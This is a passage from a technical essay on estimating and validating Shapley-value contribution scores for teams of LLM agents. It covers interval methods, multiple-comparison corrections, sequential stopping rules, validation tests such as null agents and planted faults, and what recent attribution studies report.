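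| Beta interval | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.69 | −0.04 to 0.33 |

The bootstrap's standard errors are 11 per cent smaller than the plug-in ones because resampling in effect divides by r rather than r − 1. The intervals differ most for the coder, whose Beta interval lies more than 0.1 lower than the others. The prior pulls every rate towards one half, so the full team's rate falls from 1 to an average of 0.86, and the rates of the planner and tester alone rise from 0 to 0.14. Both changes lower the coder's score.

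In this batch the pull happens to centre the coder's interval on the true score of 0.500. Over many batches, however, the centre is too low, averaging 0.405. By a normal approximation, the interval contains the true score in a little under 90 per cent of batches. A prior that gives more weight to single agents failing would do better here, and with 30 runs per coalition the choice of prior would hardly matter.

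### Why few runs mislead

All the standard errors in the table are too small, mainly because some coalitions always failed or always succeeded. The full team succeeded five times out of five, so the plug-in formula and the bootstrap both give its success rate a variance of zero.

The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the true rates that are compatible with the result. After five successes in five runs, the 95 per cent interval extends from 0.478 to 1, because a team with a true rate of 0.478 would succeed five times in a row 2.5 per cent of the time. At the lower end, the single-run variance would be 0.2495, close to the maximum of 0.25. The team in the example, with its true rate of 0.70, succeeds five times in a row in 17 per cent of batches.

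With five runs per coalition, 98 per cent of batches contain at least one non-empty coalition whose results are all the same, so developers will almost always meet this problem.

#### The case against normal approximations

The plug-in interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Anthropic's guidance on model evaluations recommends this approach. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025).

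In their main experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Beta intervals came close to 95 per cent coverage at every size, as did Wilson intervals, which use a different approximation whose width does not shrink to zero when the observed rate is 0 or 1. For five successes in five, the Wilson interval starts at 0.57. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

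They also answer two objections. The first is that normal intervals suffice when their assumptions hold. They reply that it is hard to tell how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples. The second objection concerns priors. They tested cases where the true rates did not follow the assumed prior, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal intervals.

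Those tests cover one success rate or the difference between two. A Shapley score combines many rates, so the prior's effects on those rates can add up, as they do for the coder. Developers who use Beta intervals should repeat the calculation with a second prior and check whether their conclusion changes.

Later work mostly refines this advice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. But the paper finds that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail results, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, performs worse above about 125 items.

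Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that the older methods work at moderate sample sizes. In their simulations of 99 problems with five runs each, normal intervals calculated from the problem averages covered the true mean in 92.7 to 94.9 per cent of cases. The two-level bootstrap reached 94.9 to 95.6 per cent, partly because it counts some noise twice, which offsets the usual narrowness of its intervals. The choice of procedure therefore matters little with about a hundred tasks, but it matters a lot with one failed task and five runs.

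#### An interval without a prior

Bowyer and colleagues mention an interval for the difference between two rates that Newcombe proposed in 1998. It combines the Wilson limits of the separate rates, and the same idea works for any weighted sum. If l_S and u_S are the Wilson limits for coalition S, the lower limit of agent i's score is

$$\hat\phi_i-\sqrt{\sum_{a_i(S)>0}a_i(S)^2(\hat p_S-l_S)^2+\sum_{a_i(S)<0}a_i(S)^2(u_S-\hat p_S)^2}$$

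The formula for the upper limit adds the square root instead and swaps the roles of l and u. On the batch, this gives intervals of 0.02 to 0.44 for the planner, 0.37 to 0.78 for the coder and −0.06 to 0.36 for the tester. The coder's interval now extends further down than up, as it should, because the true success rate of a team that has never failed can be lower than the observed 100% but not higher.

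### Which uncertainty the interval covers

An interval describes how much the score would vary if the developers repeated the measurement, so they must decide what the repetition would change.

| What changes in the repetition | What to resample | What narrows the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same tasks | Runs within each task | More runs or more tasks |
| Tasks | Tasks, with their runs | Mostly more tasks |
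| Kinds of work | Whole groups of tasks | Mostly more groups |
| Sampled coalitions | Coalitions or joining orders | Running every coalition |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first source *prediction noise* and the second *data noise*.

The last row applies only if the developers sample coalitions. As Shah warned, intervals based on the variation between joining orders leave out the noise in the stored coalition values. With the stored rates from this batch, the planner's interval would shrink toward 0.233 as the number of orders grows, and would eventually exclude the true score.

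#### Attempts, tasks and scenarios

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) arranges the first three sources in levels. Attempts belong to tasks, and tasks belong to scenarios, such as retail or banking, each with its own tools and starting state. At every level, the variance of an average combines real differences between the units with noise from the level below. For attempts and tasks, this is the familiar σ²_B/m + σ²_W/(mr).

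Their illustration has 20 tasks with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 0.4825. The standard error was 0.073 when they accounted for attempts being grouped by task, and 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. Noise between attempts at the same task contributed only 0.020. With more attempts per task, the standard error that assumed independence kept falling towards zero, although there were still only 20 tasks.

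Milletarì and Kundu also compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. These are the gains in the average success rate:

| Scenario | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | 0.093 | 0.011 |
| Car insurance | 0.086 | 0.011 |
| Consulting | 0.088 | 0.011 |
| Retail | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Banking support | 0.145 | 0.012 |

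The average gain is 0.090. For these five scenarios alone, the standard errors in the table give an interval of about 0.081 to 0.100. But if the five are a sample of the work a business might assign, the interval must also include the variation between scenarios. A *t*-interval from the five values runs from 0.044 to 0.137, which is about five times as wide, and adding tasks to the same scenarios would not narrow it much.

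For Shapley scores, developers can average an agent's per-task scores within each scenario and then average the scenario scores. They can calculate the standard error from the spread at the highest level they want to generalise over. For example, if they want to generalise to new scenarios, they can use the spread of the scenario scores.

A bootstrap gives poor confidence intervals when there are only a few groups to resample. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, and resampled whole repositories. Nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the score on the full benchmark 91 per cent of the time when the set had eight repositories, and 53 per cent of the time when it had two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same data.

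Qiu takes the missing information from earlier evaluations. If ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source and the set has V tasks per source, multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) accounts for the grouping. Results from ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench gave ρ = 0.037, so a set with 20 tasks from each of two repositories needs intervals about 1.3 times as wide. The wider intervals raised coverage to 94 or 95 per cent. A team that has worked on many projects may have similar data, but for a Shapley score, ρ must be calculated from the agent's score on each task, not from the full team's success rate.

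### From scores to an order

Two agents may differ even if their confidence intervals overlap. The plug-in intervals for the planner (0.03 to 0.43) and coder (0.40 to 0.86) overlap, but the interval for the gap between them runs from 0.01 to 0.79, which excludes zero. This can happen because the standard error of a gap is usually smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors. It is never larger than that sum, so intervals that do not overlap show a difference.

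The retail scenario in Thinkingbox is an extreme case. The average success rate was 0.640 before training and 0.679 after, with standard errors of about 0.04, so the two intervals overlap heavily. But because both versions attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the gain was only 0.008, which puts the gain nearly five standard errors from zero.

Developers should therefore calculate an interval for the gap itself, which any of the three procedures can produce. The plug-in method uses the gap's variance, derived earlier, and the other two subtract one agent's score from the other's in every draw.

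#### Several pairs at once

Three agents form only three pairs, but eight form 28. If all eight had equal true scores, the developers would expect 1.4 false differences from testing every pair at the 5 per cent level. Testing many tasks causes the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu count 164 of their 507 tasks as significantly changed, using a separate 95 per cent interval for each. If the training had changed nothing, about 25 tasks would still appear significantly changed by chance.

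The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5 per cent among the k pairs. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It needs a *p*-value for each pair, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the true gap were zero. The developers compare the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. For the batch, using plug-in standard errors:

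| Pair | Gap | Standard error | *p*-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder over tester | 0.500 | 0.187 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Coder over planner | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| Planner over tester | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.53 | 0.050 |

Only the coder's lead over the tester passes the stricter threshold. The coder's lead over the planner looked significant only when tested on its own. With five runs per coalition, the standard errors are probably too small, so even the lead over the tester deserves some caution.

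Arawjo objects that Bonferroni is too strict when comparisons share data. Gaps between Shapley scores do share data, and the developers can account for this with the bootstrap or Beta draws. In each draw, they measure how many standard errors each gap lies from its average and keep the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these largest distances replaces 1.96 in all the intervals. If every coalition is equally noisy, this percentile is about 2.34 for three agents and 3.03 for eight, compared with 2.39 and 3.12 under Bonferroni, so the intervals are only about 2–3% narrower.

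Even large samples can leave the ranking of close competitors uncertain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four pairs, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 per cent power. Treating the 14 subjects as groups of related questions raised the number of such pairs to six.

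#### Probabilities of each rank

When the agents' order remains uncertain, developers can report how uncertain it is. Each Beta draw produces a complete ranking, so the share of draws in which an agent comes last estimates the probability that it has the lowest true score. In the batch, this probability is about 69 per cent for the tester, 31 per cent for the planner and less than 1 per cent for the coder.

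The bootstrap shows less uncertainty in the ranking. It puts the planner ahead of the tester in 64 per cent of draws, the tester ahead in 14 per cent, and the two level in the rest. With ties split evenly, the tester ranks last in 75 per cent of draws. The difference comes from the planner and tester alone, which failed in all five runs, so resampling those runs always gives the same result.

Zhou and colleagues used the two-level bootstrap to give each of their 16 models a range of ranks. Most of the 95 per cent ranges spanned two to four positions, and only one model had a definite rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest pass rate, came first in 57 per cent of the draws. Zhou and colleagues did not correct for the number of pairs, because they wanted to show how little the data separated the models and a correction would only have left more pairs unresolved. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*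 (2026) also finds wide ranges on agent leaderboards, with many neighbouring models about as likely to be in one order as in the other.

The developers could more simply report the set of agents that may have the lowest score. They would leave out an agent only if another scores significantly lower after correcting for the comparison of several pairs. In the batch, they would leave out the coder because the tester scores significantly lower, and keep the planner and tester. If the correction works as intended, such a set contains the agent with the lowest true score in at least 95 per cent of measurements.

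Dividing all the agents into tied groups is harder. Here the coder and planner do not differ significantly, and neither do the planner and tester, but the coder and tester do. The planner could share a group with either, so a table of tied groups should include the rule for assigning agents to groups or a list of the unresolved pairs.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

Developers who pay for every run will want to stop as soon as the order is clear. But if they test the gap after each round and stop at the first significant result, every test adds another chance of a false positive. With normally distributed results and no true gap, one test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. Five equally spaced tests raise this to 14 per cent, ten to 19 per cent and fifty to 32 per cent. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is eventually certain.

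A betting rule allows a test after every round of one run per relevant coalition. For the coder and planner, the gap observed in round t is

$$D_t=\tfrac12\,\bigl[X_C-X_P+X_{CT}-X_{PT}\bigr]$$

where each X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rule has three steps:

1. Start two accounts with 1 unit each.
2. After every round, multiply the first account by 1 + D_t/2 and the second by 1 − D_t/2.
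3. Declare a difference if the average of the two accounts reaches 20.

If the true gap is zero, the bets are fair and the expected average stays at 1. The probability that the average ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developers check it. This guarantee requires independent rounds with unchanged success rates, but not a normal approximation or a variance estimate. To test three pairs, the developers would raise the threshold to 60.

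The rule requires more runs than the fixed test. It cannot detect a difference before the tenth round, even if the coder's coalitions always succeed and the planner's always fail. At their true success rates, it takes about 25 rounds on average, or 100 runs, to distinguish the two, compared with about 12 rounds for the fixed test with 80 per cent power. For the planner and tester, the rule takes more than 700 rounds on average, compared with 491 for the fixed test. Kotawala reports a similar drawback for a different sequential method, which has a threshold about twice the ordinary one and leaves one more pair of MMLU-Pro models unresolved.

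The developers should also set a maximum number of rounds, since the rule may never stop if the true gap is zero. If they reach the maximum first, they report the pair as unresolved. An ordinary 95 per cent interval calculated when the rule stops is still misleading, because the rule tends to stop when the observed gap is unusually large.

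## Testing whether an attribution can support a failure finding

A confidence interval covers only the variation the developers sampled. It does not reveal a bug in the code that removes agents, a time limit that penalises large teams, or a model update halfway through the runs. Developers can look for such problems by repeating the measurement, adding agents whose correct scores they know, breaking one agent on purpose, and repairing the agent they blame.

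### Repeating the whole measurement

A repeat should use fresh runs on another day, and fresh tasks if the target is an average over tasks. Suppose the developers in the three-agent example measure every coalition five times, then later repeat the whole set of measurements. The coder ranks first both times in about nine cases out of ten. The planner and tester rank in the same order both times in 33 per cent of cases and in opposite orders in 29 per cent. In the other 38 per cent, they tie at least once.

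If two agents swap order when the runs are repeated, either the noise is too large to rank them or conditions have changed. Agreement between two repeats is weak evidence for a ranking, because two random rankings agree half the time for two agents and one time in six for three. If conditions have not changed, the developers should pool the two sets of runs.

Repeating a measurement cannot reveal an error that both measurements share. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that, in large social simulations, scores from a small panel of highly visible agents differ structurally from scores from the full system. Measuring the same panel again would reproduce the error.

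### Adding agents with known scores

A *null agent* joins the team but sends no messages and uses no tools. If its presence changes nothing, its true score is 0 and the other agents' true scores stay the same. Adding one to the three-agent example doubles the number of coalitions from 8 to 16. With five runs of each coalition, the null agent's estimated score has a standard error of 0.089. If the null agent scores 0.08, the developers should not treat a tester's score of 0.08 as strong evidence that the tester affected the results.

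A null score clearly below zero shows that merely having an extra member lowers performance, for example because it uses up part of a shared time limit. A score clearly above zero suggests that its presence helps the others, for example by giving them an extra turn. Either effect probably distorts the real agents' scores too. A null score near zero is reassuring only if the standard error is small. With five runs per coalition, the developers would miss a true effect of −0.05 in about nine measurements out of ten. The extra runs are still useful, because if the null agent does nothing, each coalition is equivalent with or without it, and the developers can combine the results.

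The intervention needs a similar check. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* traces which earlier statements an agent's output depends on, then tests 160 of these links by deleting the earlier statements and running the agent again. In a sham condition, the same editing procedure rewords the text but keeps its meaning. The expected statement appeared in 96 per cent of outputs after the sham edit and in 2 per cent after the deletion, so the missing content caused the change, not the editing. Developers can run a similar test by using their replacement code to swap an agent for an identical one, with the same model and prompt. If this changes the success rate, the replacement code is at fault.

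Another option is to add a second copy of an existing agent. Two agents with the same model, prompt, tools and position should have equal true Shapley scores, so any difference between their estimates is noise. With two testers in the example and five runs per coalition, the standard error of the difference is 0.123. The two testers' estimates would typically differ by about 0.10, which is twice the gap between the true scores of the planner and the tester.

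If the copies' scores differ by more than noise can explain, the system treats the copies differently, perhaps because one always speaks first. The WorkBench team that Lu and colleagues studied already includes two such agents, with the same role and the same tools for email and customer records. Nothing distinguishes them in the independent layout, but in the centralised layout an orchestrator assigns work to numbered agents and could favour one. Developers should compare the copies with each other rather than with the original agent, whose score can change when a substitute becomes available.

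### Planting a known fault

The developers can also damage one agent deliberately and check whether the damage shows in the scores. The next table shows true scores in two invented cases. In the first, the planner often asks for the wrong file format, which lowers the success rates to 0 for P, 0.30 for PC, 0.05 for PT and 0.45 for PCT. In the second, a fault in the coder halves the success rate of every coalition that includes the coder.

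| | No fault | Faulty planner | Faulty coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team's success rate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Planner's score | 0.125 | −0.050 | 0.083 |
| Coder's score | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| Tester's score | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.046 |

The coder has the highest score in every column, so blaming the top scorer would miss the faulty planner. Blaming the lowest scorer would find the faulty planner, but would blame the tester when the coder is at fault. In both cases the faulty agent is the one whose score fell most from the healthy baseline. Developers who measured the team while it worked well can use this comparison, but a team that has always failed has no healthy baseline.

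The test also needs enough runs to detect the fault. With five runs per coalition, the fall of 0.175 in the planner's score has a standard error of 0.124, and the developers would detect it only 29 per cent of the time. Twenty runs per coalition raise this to 80 per cent. These figures assume that the developers reuse the earlier results for coalitions without the planner, which the fault cannot affect. If the scores do not reveal a planted fault, the developers should check whether the full team's success rate fell. If it did not, the other agents may have corrected the fault. A clear fall means that either the measurement is too noisy or the intervention does not expose that kind of fault.

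*Semantic Cooperative Games* includes a related experiment with 50 cases of each of four kinds of work: summarising meetings, calculating from tables and text, applying legal rules and answering medical questions. The experiment planted weak, medium or strong false statements in one agent at a time and measured how far the team's score dropped. The agents' contribution scores from undisturbed runs had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with these drops when the false statements were medium or strong, but only 0.61 when they were weak.

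These correlations are weaker evidence when the team is small. For legal rules the correlation was 0.70 even with strong faults, and if that team had five agents, 12 per cent of random rankings would do at least as well. The experiment also tests whether damaging a large contributor does more harm, which is easier than identifying the damaged agent from the scores.

### Repairing the blamed agent

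The most useful test for developers is to change the agent they blame and measure whether the team improves on new tasks. The tasks should be new because an agent singled out for poor results on one set of tasks will tend to look worse on that set than it really is. Lu and colleagues tested their changes on 200 tasks per benchmark that they had not used for scoring or for rewriting prompts.

Removing the agent with the most favourable removal score raised success by 3.5 percentage points and reduced token use by 26.5 per cent on the separate WorkBench tasks, but the same kind of removal lowered success on BrowseComp-Plus. Rewriting the prompts of one to three top-ranked WorkBench agents raised success by 10.5 to 15 percentage points.

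A repair test needs two controls. The first is to rerun the unchanged team, which may succeed by luck. In the three-agent example, it does so in 70 per cent of reruns of the failed task, so a developer who rewrote any prompt and reran the task once would probably see a success even if the rewrite had no effect. The second is to make the same kind of change to an agent not blamed for the failure, since a better prompt might help whichever agent receives it.

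*CAM* (2026), a method for analysing teams that write code, reports a 73.3 per cent success rate in repairing failures by optimising the three features it ranks as most important. This figure supports the ranking only if the system recovers much less often when developers rerun it unchanged or optimise three low-ranked features instead.

Running about 200 new tasks once before and once after the change gives 80 per cent power to detect a gain of 10 points, assuming the same noise within tasks as in the *AgentLens* data and an equal gain on every task. If the change does not help, the developers may have blamed the wrong agent, or their new prompt may be no better than the old one. A successful change does not prove that they blamed the right agent, because a stricter tester might raise the success rate by catching the planner's mistakes.

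### What published attributions can support

Three recent studies of language-model agents report less about their noise than these tests require. The table lists what each study states about its attributions, based on the abstract of the MetaGPT study and the main texts of the other two.

| | *Agent That Matters* (MetaGPT) | *Semantic Cooperative Games* (medical test) | Tang and colleagues (extreme events) |
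|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Not stated | 3 | 10, 10 and 20 |
| Coalitions | Not stated | 7, all except the empty one | 1,000 samples per event |
| Runs per coalition | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tasks | Two benchmarks, number of tasks not stated | 50 cases | 5 events per model in each of 3 simulations |
| Intervals | Not stated | None for the scores | Standard deviations for summary measures, none for individual scores |

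#### The MetaGPT team

*Agent That Matters*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested MetaGPT on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It reports that the product manager was dominant, as described earlier, and that the quality engineer had a negligible or negative effect.

The finding about the product manager would probably hold despite the noise. If no coalition succeeds without an agent, no other agent can have a higher true Shapley score. In a team of five that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, such an agent must score at least 0.16. With one run on each of HumanEval's 164 problems, worst-case noise would give each score a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.035. But another agent could be equally indispensable and have the same score. The product manager might also be indispensable because of how the software is set up, if the other agents cannot start without the product manager's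 document.

Readers cannot judge the finding about the quality engineer without an interval. A score of −0.02 with a margin of 0.035 would be compatible with slight harm, no effect or a small benefit. The developers can call an effect negligible only if the whole interval lies within a range they consider unimportant, because an interval that includes zero could also include effects large enough to matter.

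#### The medical team

The medical test in *Semantic Cooperative Games* mainly evaluates a method that estimates each agent's contribution from one recorded run. It compares these estimates with Shapley scores calculated from all seven coalitions. The rank correlation with the Shapley scores was 0.814 for the method and 0.575 for leave-one-out scores. If these figures are averages over the 50 cases and each correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 between cases, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.10 unless the two are negatively correlated. Chance variation between cases would then be unlikely to explain the method's advantage over leave-one-out.

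The main analysis left out grading criteria on which the judge's grades changed between runs. This makes the reference scores more stable, but the result applies only to criteria that the judge grades consistently. The agents also worked separately, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when agents respond to each other.

#### Extreme events in simulations

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network. They recorded events such as a surge in market risk and treated every action before the event as a player. To remove an action, they replaced it with one that experts had marked as safe, then replayed the simulation with the other actions unchanged. They calculated each agent's score by adding up the scores of its actions.

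Since the replay fixes every action, the language models' randomness affects which events occur but not the coalition values. There were only five events for each model and simulation. The scores also contain sampling error. In a small check with 20 actions, scores estimated from 1,000 samples nearly always had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact scores. But the main experiments had 14 to 21 times as many actions, and cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest scores.

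The timing result is convincing. Tang and colleagues calculated how long before the event most of the risk had accumulated, as a fraction of the time until the event. Averaged over five models, this was 0.66 in the economy and 0.09 in the market, a difference of more than ten standard errors. The differences between models are less certain. The largest in the economy, 0.33, is only 2.3 standard errors, and it is the largest of ten comparisons.

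Their claim that a small group of agents typically drives extreme events is weaker. It rests on the Gini coefficient of the agents' absolute scores, which is 0 when all are equal and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. Random differences alone can raise the coefficient. If all the scores came from one normal distribution centred on zero, it would average about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty. The social network had twenty agents and coefficients of 0.33 to 0.40, so those results give no evidence of an unusually dominant group. The economy's coefficients, 0.46 to 0.61, are higher than chance would suggest, but they don't show that the same agents would dominate the next event.

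Tang and colleagues also replaced the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones. This lowered the risk more than replacing randomly chosen actions did in all 15 combinations of model and simulation, so the scores contain information about the recorded events. But the test used the same events as the scoring, so it doesn't show that restraining the highest-scoring agents would prevent future events. In the economy simulation with Qwen-Plus, replacing only the top three actions raised the risk by 32 per cent.

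### When a language model makes the diagnosis

Developers may prefer to give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask which agent was responsible. The model's answer can also change from run to run. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic diagnosis on 90 failures of microservices, the small connected programs behind many websites. In three passes over the same data, Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Luna, ranked a correct cause first in 62, 69 and 76 per cent of cases.

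Results on individual failures varied more than these averages show. Codex and another agent that queried the data answered 32 to 36 per cent of the cases correctly in some passes but not in others. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, this fell to 7 or 8 per cent, and the accuracy of whole passes differed by at most 4.5 points. These were failures of ordinary software, so the rates may differ for teams of agents.

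Codex's three passes on Luna also differed more than independent errors would explain. Given the number of cases with mixed results, the standard deviation between passes should have been about 3.5 points, but it was 6.7. Chance alone would produce a spread this large about 3 per cent of the time. Something may have affected whole passes, such as a change in how the provider served the model.

Changing the diagnosing model adds another source of variation. *Semantic Cooperative Games* used five models to analyse the same 200 recorded runs. The agent rankings from four of the models had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with those from the reference model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the sizes of the scores varied more.

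Developers who use such a diagnosis should repeat it on the same log, preferably with a second model, and report how often the answers agree. Answers that agree can still be wrong. In the study by Bi and colleagues, the two agents on Luna didn't find the cause in any of their three passes in 14 to 16 per cent of cases.

### A decision rule for the three-agent example

The developers can now decide what to claim about the planner, coder and tester. Five runs per coalition put the coder first about 95 per cent of the time, but the earlier batch showed that its lead may not pass a corrected test. Fifteen runs give roughly an 80 per cent chance that it will. The rule is:

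1. Before the measurement, choose the smallest gap that would change a decision, here 0.15, and set the number of rounds at 15. With seven coalitions per round, this takes 105 runs.
2. Name an agent as the largest contributor if its lead over each of the others is significant under Holm's method.
3. Put the remaining two in order only if the gap between them is also significant.
4. Call those two practically equal if the 95 per cent interval for their gap lies entirely between −0.15 and 0.15. Otherwise, report their order as unresolved.

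With the example's true success rates, the coder usually comes out as the largest contributor, and the order of the planner and tester is unresolved. After 15 rounds, the interval for the gap between planner and tester extends about 0.20 to either side of the estimate, which is too wide to call them equal. An even chance of being able to call them equal would require about 60 runs of each of the four relevant coalitions.

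This result doesn't mean that the coder caused the original failure, which might have started with the planner's wrong file format. An agent that contributes little can also cause great damage. *Semantic Cooperative Games* found agents that added little content but had enough control over the workflow to make the whole system fail when they went wrong.

To show which mistake was decisive, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the developers need to correct the suspected mistake, rerun the rest of the attempt several times, and compare the results with reruns in which the mistake remains. The coalition scores can help the developers decide where to look, but they cannot replace this comparison.

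### What to report

A report that uses Shapley scores to explain failures should state:

- whether the scores describe one task or an average over tasks, and how the developers chose the tasks
- how they treated absent agents, including any substitute model and any coalition values fixed by rule
- the grading method and its known error rates
- the number of tasks, the runs of each coalition on each task, and the runs excluded from each coalition
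- the dates, model versions and settings, with the results of any anchor runs
- the success count for every coalition, so that readers can recalculate the scores
- intervals for the scores and for the gaps between them, what variation they cover, and any correction for multiple comparisons
- the pairs of agents whose order remains unresolved
- the results of the repeat, null-agent, duplicate, planted-fault and repair tests, including failures and any tests the developers did not run
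- the number of passes and the rate of agreement, if a language model made a diagnosis
- whether the conclusion concerns contribution to success or the cause of a particular failure, and the evidence for it
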